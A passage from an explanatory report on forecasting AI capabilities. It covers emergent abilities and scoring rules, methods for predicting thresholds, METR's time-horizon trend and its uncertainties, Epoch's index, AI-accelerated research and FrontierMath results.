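| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

A model that gets half the steps right will usually score zero on a test of 100 such questions. Raising accuracy per step from 50% to 80%, the largest improvement in the table, adds only 11 points to the score for full answers, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds 49.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict rule but used many more questions, even the small models were right more often than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.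 They then produced "emergent" abilities in image models, which weren't known for sudden jumps, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

A jump in a test score is not enough to show that anything changed suddenly inside the model. Forecasters who can measure accuracy on each step may see progress years before the model starts getting full answers right.

But users usually need the full answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei defended the earlier reports of emergence by arguing that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Even if partial-credit scores rise smoothly, usable answers arrive just as suddenly.

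A small error in forecasting accuracy per step also causes a large error in forecasting full answers. If per-step accuracy turns out to be 93% or 97% instead of 95%, success on ten steps is 48% or 74% instead of 60%. For a hundred steps, the chance of full success is 0.6% at 95% accuracy per step, but 37% at 99%. The formula is approximate because errors aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and because a model that checks its own work can recover from a mistake.

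### Jumps that the scoring rule doesn't explain

Schaeffer and colleagues were careful not to claim that language models can't have emergent abilities, and some jumps remain under gentler scoring rules. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, by the probability that models gave to the right answer, and the scores still stayed flat and then rose.

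*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) also traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models place on the wrong options. Suppose a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and a tempting wrong answer 5%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the smaller model did.

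Chance during training also matters. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small public Pythia models, training ten copies of each size from different random starting values. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten copies did at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. This probability would reflect any small improvement, so a harsh scoring rule can't have created the jump.

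The researchers also traced the jump to the model learning which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying these attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the missing performance.

If luck decides whether a small model acquires an ability, a graph with one model per size can be misleading. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models of the same size trained on addition fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. The researchers could produce either a smooth curve or a sudden jump by choosing which runs to plot. A better forecast would give the probability that a model of a given size will have the ability. However, the largest Pythia model in Baherwani's experiments is about 1/400 the size of GPT-3, and luck may not play as large a part in frontier models.

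Researchers who know which internal mechanism produces an ability can also use it to predict, during a single training run, that the ability is about to appear. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 tiny models and looked for an attention pattern that precedes the ability to copy repeated text. The pattern appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of the run. But in an artificial language where the same pattern was useful for something else, it also appeared in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning to copy. Combining the pattern with a second signal removed these false alarms. The method requires knowing an ability's mechanism in advance, and nobody yet knows the mechanism for most abilities.

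### Measuring success rates that are too low to see

OpenAI dropped the hardest HumanEval problems because small models almost never solved them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such low success rates directly in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem until it succeeds once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. They then estimate the success rate by dividing successes by attempts.

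They then fitted the rates with the formula

success rate = e^(−c / N^α)

where N is again the number of parameters, and c and α are fitted constants. Each time the model grows by a fixed factor, the logarithm of the success rate shrinks by a fixed factor. Suppose each increase in size halves the logarithm, which is the same as taking the square root of the rate. A success rate of 0.001% then becomes 0.3%, 5.6%, 24% and 49%. On an ordinary test of 100 questions with one attempt each, the first two models would probably both score zero and the ability would seem to appear from nowhere. With enough attempts, a researcher could see it coming from the first model.

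Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the results of a model with 2.4 billion. They made one forecast by fitting the average success rate on each test and another by fitting a separate curve to each question. The errors here are percentages of the actual rate:

| Test | Actual success rate | Error, fitting the average | Error, fitting each question |
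|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and other text | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Date Understanding (working out dates) | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji) | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The paper's abstract gives the 0.05% figure, which is the smallest of the eight errors. The others are still small for such low success rates. The bigger limitation is that the target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit. Because the data grew in proportion, the target used about 2.6 times the compute, compared with a thousandfold for OpenAI's forecast.

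The formula also failed on some tasks. Hu and colleagues tried eight that required models to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples. On five of them, success grew faster with size than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded even in 100,000 attempts. The researchers prove that a chain of steps can't explain the faster growth if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits overall success. They suggest instead that a model contains several competing ways of solving a task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows, though they describe their test of this idea as superficial.

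Like pass@N, PassUntil needs a way to check every attempt and works only where a lucky guess is unlikely.

### Fine-tuning small models to find the threshold

Snell and colleagues approached the same problem by fine-tuning small models on the task. They had noticed that an ability appears in weaker models with fine-tuning than with prompting, and in even weaker models when there is more fine-tuning data.

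They began with versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. They fine-tuned these on varying amounts of data from a task and recorded the loss at which scores began to rise above chance. Here loss means the loss from the original training, before fine-tuning. They then fitted a curve for how that threshold moves with the amount of data:

threshold loss = k × (log D)^α + c

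where D is now the number of fine-tuning examples. To find where the ability would appear without fine-tuning, they extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which the researchers had kept out of the fit, supplied the true answer.

On all four tasks, the forecast came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. By leaving out the more advanced versions of the small model, Snell and colleagues also measured how far ahead the method works:

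| Task | Furthest successful forecast, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

The GSM8K figure deserves some caution, because a forecast from slightly more advanced models narrowly failed.

An error of 0.1 nats can also mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a hard programming test on which Meta's Llama 2 models almost always failed. They forecast that the ability would appear 0.15 nats beyond the largest Llama 2 model, which meant going from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats would change the predicted model size by a factor of nearly three. No Llama 2 model was large enough to test the forecast.

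It isn't clear why fine-tuning moves the threshold at which an ability appears. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability that is already partly there, or it may speed up learning that larger models would do anyway. The forecast doesn't depend on which explanation is right. But the method needs training examples for the task, so someone must already know which ability to look for.

### How often the curves hold

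Forecasts of a few benchmarks could have succeeded because the benchmarks chosen were easy to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance fell as models grew, went up and down, improved suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

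That percentage depends on how researchers set up their tests. CommonsenseQA gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another that used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models it tested had such similar losses. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from poor measurement, but a forecaster can't easily tell which part. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the variety of curves a major obstacle to extrapolation, since no single formula fits them all.

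Researchers at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy directly from compute, without going through loss. They used

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

which closely resembles the formulas from OpenAI and Hu and colleagues. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted accuracy for guessing. Across twelve popular benchmarks, their forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times the compute missed by an average of two percentage points. The worst miss was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

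The two results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues used one consistent training method and fitted their curves only to models that scored at least five points above chance. That cutoff is sensible for predicting how quickly a visible ability will improve, but it excludes the flat part of the curve, which is the part at issue in the dispute about emergence.

Training methods change over time, so a curve fitted to last year's models may not fit next year's. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of public models to estimate a near-best score for each amount of training compute, one that 98% of models would fall below. They then checked the estimates against models from the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the estimates stayed within two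 percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the estimates, probably because methods for further training a base model had improved. The checks covered only amounts of compute that the older models had used, so they show how well the estimates hold up over time but not how well they extend to larger models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think this approach misses what matters. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a companion piece to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that a steady line on a graph often continues for another year or two. But they say nobody knows what level of perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) corresponds to what level of skill at chess, let alone to the ability to kill everyone, so people have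 to run the AI to find out.

Some of a large model's abilities can be predicted from smaller ones. OpenAI knew roughly how well GPT-4 would write short programs before the model had finished training. Snell and colleagues located the thresholds at which four abilities appear, using models that hadn't reached them, apart from a few borderline cases on GSM8K. But these forecasters had chosen a task in advance, could score it, and had models that sometimes succeeded at it or could learn it from examples. They would have had no data to fit for an ability that nobody had thought to test. Even with a test, the longest forecast from below a threshold reached 4.3 times the compute of the models it was based on. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Bengio and colleagues report, that would give about eleven months' notice.

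## METR's time horizon: a trend whose slope and measuring instrument both changed

Outsiders can seldom use these methods on the newest models, because AI companies have mostly stopped publishing how much compute they train with. When Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled public records for 62 AI systems, every closed model from 2026 in the sample lacked an estimate. (A closed model is one whose developer keeps its parameters private.)

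METR extrapolates a trend that doesn't require compute figures. It estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people, and plots this time horizon against the model's release date. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit the plot with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development, and note that the New York Times compared it to Moore's law.

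### From timed tasks to a trend

METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no usable times, it relies mainly on expert estimates. The task suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, the shortest taking about a second and the longest more than twenty hours.

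An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. Written in odds, the formula is

odds of success = (h / t)^β

where t is the human time for the task. METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so h is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. This is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Here are two imaginary models with the same 50% horizon of four hours:

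| Human time for the task | Success rate if β = 1 | Success rate if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 16% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1, or h × (1/4)^(1/β). It is one hour for the first model and 24 minutes for the second.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an AI with a four-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded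 at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a new contractor would be, and someone who already knew the project would usually be faster.

In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of the frontier models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizon estimates don't use release dates, so the method doesn't build exponential growth into the results. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a curve whose growth rate keeps increasing.

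### Three doubling times

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. METR updated the measurement again in November, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Starting from a horizon of five hours, the three rates lead to very different places:

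| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| 4.3 months | 35 hours | 240 hours |
| 3.6 months | 50 hours | 510 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the last column runs from less than a week and a half of work to nearly thirteen weeks.

METR changed which models and tasks it counted, so the three rates don't simply show AI speeding up. On the original set of tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for all models and 165 days for those released since 2023. Changing the tasks then shortened the post-2023 figure to 131 days. The choice of models and the choice of tasks each account for about half of the drop from 196 days to 131. When METR put the early models back, using their old estimates, the doubling time returned to 196 days.

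The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 4.7 doublings to 5.9.

Costa measured this stretching across the seven models that METR had scored on both versions. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.2 gives about 137 days, so the stretch accounts for most of the change. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had no fixed rule for selecting tasks, so it can't say that either slope is correct.

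The January release also gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, shorter than the 3.6 months reported in November, so the November figure alone doesn't show that progress sped up during 2026. A year or two of data contains few record-setting models, and each new one can change the estimate a lot. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days that year, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by then, so the faster trend somewhat disappointed him.

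### Cotra's forecast of 24 hours

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published predictions for the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied a bit less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that the trend had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

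Five weeks later METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its plot. The model's horizon, after a correction in early March, was about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that after ten more months of such progress, agents were unlikely to still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. She gave more weight to the individual tasks than to the 12-hour estimate. METR's set included 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written an imperfect web browser and C compiler from very precise specifications. Her new guess for the horizon at the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

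Like Todd, Cotra had placed her January median only a little above the old trend. Two weeks after she published, METR released the 4.3-month doubling time, which would have given her a forecast of about 35 hours. Her March guess may have been too high. Faisal reports that by November models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is at the top of Cotra's January range and less than half of her March guess, though METR had changed the tasks again and the year wasn't over.

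### Why the estimate for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours

METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than twelve times the lower, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or almost sixteen months of progress at 4.3 months per doubling.

To calculate the interval, METR draws random samples of its own data, with repeats, first choosing groups of similar tasks, then tasks within them, then attempts. It fits the curve to each sample and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. For a model with a one-hour horizon, every sample includes plenty of both passes and failures. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks, so the point where its curve fell to 50% depended on a small number of long ones. A sample that left out several of its failures put that point at a much longer task length. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval is far beyond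 anything METR had tested.

The January update had raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the larger set was nearly saturated. In May METR added a notice to its website saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

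Human times are uncertain even for shorter tasks. METR calculated in March 2026 that 80% of individual attempts come within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimates come within a factor of four. These errors don't simply cancel out, because the tasks listed as longest will include a disproportionate number whose length METR has overestimated. The horizons of the best models depend on these longest tasks.

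The choice of curve can also distort the estimate. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was strictly better. This happened because occasional failures on very easy tasks make the logistic curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, as one would expect from a better record.

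METR tried other changes as well. The figures for capping task lengths and correcting for error apply its general estimates for recent models to the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count all tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours |
| Correct for random error in human times | about 8 hours, but anywhere from 5 to 12 |
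| Use a different reasonable curve | as low as 8 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours |

Nearly all of the difference in the last result came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning optimisation tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at that kind of work. METR concludes that a handful of tasks can change a model's horizon a great deal. The result also raises the suspicion that Opus 4.6 had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them.

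All these changes lower the estimate, so 12 hours was probably somewhat high. The lower estimates are still within the original interval, except perhaps at the extreme end of the error correction. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Many of these criticisms matter less to a forecaster than they seem to. If every estimate of how long a task takes humans were double the true value, every model's horizon would be doubled too. On a logarithmic plot, the line would be one doubling too high, but its slope would be the same. A forecast of when models will reach a given horizon would be off by one doubling time, no matter how far in the future that date was.

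*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final trend. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the January rate. METR also ignores failed human attempts, although someone giving up after six hours is evidence that a task is long. Including those attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, the opposite direction from the downward corrections in the table above. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these checks.

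An error that grows or shrinks with task length changes the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which nobody outside METR can test. Those people would finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the newest models' horizons would be too low. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the reported one.

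The problems at the top of the scale also affect the slope, because they apply mainly to the newest models. If the right figure for Opus 4.6 were seven hours instead of 12, its rise over GPT-4 would shrink from 7.7 doublings by about three quarters of a doubling, or about a tenth. That would matter little for a line fitted through all the models since 2023, but a great deal for detecting an acceleration from the last two or three.

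Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem at shorter task lengths. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the shape of that relationship from data on 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose by a roughly constant amount per doubling over most of the range, but hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's.

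They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes, so around three of the 7.7 doublings between it and Opus 4.6 fall inside the flat stretch and probably took less improvement than the others. This is a reason to give more weight to the trend above 30 minutes when predicting future horizons.

Costa's main criticism is that the data can't show what caused the trend. Of the 62 systems in the audit, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. None of the 35 open-weight systems (whose parameters anyone can download) had a horizon. Seven is far too few to separate the effect of compute from the effects of better data and training methods. Forecasters can still extend the line by date, but they have little basis for estimating how much its slope would change if, for example, companies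 could no longer increase compute as quickly.

The audit also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results it had collected, or 73%, came from METR. That probably overstates the concentration a little, because the 52 results appear to be the 50% and 80% horizons of the same 26 systems, with each system's pair taken from a single fitted curve. Counting each system once would lower the share to 58%. Most of the evidence would still come from one organisation's tasks, and flaws in those tasks can't be found by repeating measurements with them.

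### Longer tasks, and tasks without a checkable answer

METR responded to the saturation with new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, says that the new set includes far longer tasks and more open-ended work. The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers.

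Even with better timing, very long tasks would be hard to measure, because many can be split into shorter ones. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Cotra points out that large software projects are partly like this too. Nobody could usefully split up an hour of debugging, but a team can divide a month's work, and almost always divides a year's work. If most year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to do projects of any size, with some copies managing others.

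Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough might itself take two months. Her point still makes the upper end of the scale hard to interpret, because going from two weeks to four might require much less new ability than going from two hours to four. If so, measured horizons could rise sharply without any change in the pace of research.

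The open-ended tasks test judgment relevant to AI research. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of these evaluations useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work of this kind, so the press accounts disagree on how close the best models came.

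A plausible cause of the gap is that reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A program can supply that score for code and for much of mathematics, but no one can quickly score the choice of a research direction. OpenAI reported the same week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Matt Putz, who co-wrote METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

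METR had earlier found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons at any given date. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It had also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the quality of the whole result than when an automatic test scored it. A forecaster therefore has some justification for applying the slope of METR's plot to another kind of work, but not the horizon length in hours.

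### Comparison with Epoch's combined index

The common scale that Ho and colleagues built is a partial check on METR's trend. Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version with current data, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. No human has to spend a week on a task to calibrate the scale, but a score such as GPT-5's 2.65 on the original version means little without other models' scores to compare it with.

Ho and colleagues therefore translated the scores into time horizons. They fitted the formula

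time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 C − 4.58)

where C is the capability score. The scores accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. This is what the formula gives for four models, next to METR's estimates from January 2026:

| Model | Capability score | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
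| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 101 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

The miss on Claude Opus 4 probably has a systematic cause. Ho and colleagues found weak evidence that Anthropic had optimised its models more for code than for tasks involving images. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a general index would tend to underrate Claude on them.

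The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The formula converts that gain into a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold each year, doubling about every four months. Ho and colleagues write "around 5 months", but the calculation in their footnote gives four, and five matches the bottom of the interval. Either figure is closer to METR's trend since 2023 than to the original seven months. Ho and colleagues used METR's horizons to fit the formula, so the result is only partly independent confirmation. But the steady rise in the scores comes from other tests, so METR's choice of tasks can't fully explain the exponential trend.

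### AI research that speeds itself up

METR also used an index of this kind in the investigation of Anthropic that led the team behind *AI 2027* to move its dates forward. METR's estimate for the company's overall progress is less exact than the factor of 1.9 it found on the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives it as roughly double the earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

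EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration. Readers can't judge the case for themselves because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

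If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must be helping researchers by a much larger factor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in stages. She took no part in METR's investigation and hadn't seen the evidence that Anthropic removed.

Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from methods that use compute more efficiently. Let c and a be their respective contributions to the yearly rate of progress. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total rate requires methods to improve 2 + c/a times as fast. Cotra estimates this multiple at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

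Better methods in turn require researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Finding improvements two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she settles on about ten times today's labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. The agreement is interesting but weak evidence, since her formula relies on guessed inputs and people often misjudge their own productivity.

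This kind of feedback is a reason to doubt that METR's line will stay straight. For the doubling time to stay constant, something has to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. In the past, steady growth in researchers and compute did this. AI labour grows as the models become more able, so each improvement can make the next one come sooner. The doubling time would then shrink as the horizon grew, curving the line upwards. Cotra thinks this could happen very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

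Progress may not keep accelerating. The difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI labour, or researchers could have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Progress might then settle at a constant rate faster than the old one, or slow down again. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but a year of faster progress is a short record for ruling them out.

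The plot would be slow to show which of these is happening. Suppose the horizon is five hours and the first doubling takes 4.3 months. If every doubling takes that long, the horizon reaches 35 hours after one year and about 240 after two. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it reaches 43 hours after one year and nearly 1,100 after two. (On the second assumption the horizon becomes infinite after 43 months, so the pattern can't continue for long.) The difference after one year is much smaller than METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6. By the time the difference was large enough to measure, models would be doing tasks that take a person half a year.

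## Mathematics problems that some model had solved at least once

Stock-taking can pick out individual tasks, whereas a trend line like METR's gives a general pace of improvement. If a model solves a problem once in thirty attempts, a forecaster can predict that later models will probably solve it every time. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) applied this idea to 290 mathematics problems in October 2025. It is the clearest test of stock-taking so far, because a computer can check the answers and models improved greatly over the following year.

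FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished problems that professional mathematicians wrote for it. Tiers 1 to 3 range from hard undergraduate problems to research questions an early doctoral student might meet. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025, consists of research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Most answers are large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so guessing almost never works. When the benchmark appeared in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems.

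### Thirty-two attempts with one model

The best single run Epoch AI had seen on Tiers 1 to 3 solved 29% of the problems. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times to find out which other problems models could solve. It also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's system that can search the web.

| Attempts per problem | GPT-5, solved at least once | Gain in points | ChatGPT Agent, solved at least once | Gain in points |
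|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

Each doubling of GPT-5's attempts added fewer points to its score than the one before. Some earlier experiments had suggested that pass@N grows in proportion to log N, which would mean that every doubling adds the same number of points. At that rate, GPT-5 would have reached 56% after 32 attempts and solved the whole benchmark after about 9,000.

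The difference comes from how a model's success rate varies between problems. With N attempts, a model will probably solve the problems it gets right more than about once in N tries. Going from 16 attempts to 32 mainly adds problems with a success rate between 1 in 16 and 1 in 32. If each such band contained the same number of problems, every doubling of attempts would add the same number, and pass@N would rise linearly with log N until the problems ran out. GPT-5 solved some problems fairly often and most of the others never, so the lower bands contained fewer and fewer problems.

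Epoch AI found that the gain from doubling the number of attempts shrank by about one percentage point each time. If that pattern continued, going to 64 attempts would add another half a point and further attempts would add nothing, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. It acknowledged that a curve that keeps rising very slowly without limit would also fit the data.

As a check, GPT-5 was given another 100 attempts at each of ten problems drawn at random from the 125 that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. This makes it unlikely that a large share of the 125 needed only more attempts, but ten is a small sample. If 30 of the 125 had been solvable this way, a random draw of ten would have missed all of them about one time in twenty.

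A model may also be able to solve a problem that it has failed 132 times. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve it about once in a thousand attempts, so it would have a 12% chance of solving it at least once in 132 attempts. It would need 709 attempts for a 50% chance.

### All models together

Epoch AI then combined these runs with others it had collected, 127 in all, from several companies' models. Together, the models had solved 165 of the 290 problems at least once, or 57%. Epoch AI called this "pass@the-kitchen-sink".

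The models mostly succeeded on the same problems. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 solved problems were each solved by at least two groups. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that nothing else had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 that nothing else had, probably because some of the problems depend on obscure results that it could find by searching the web.

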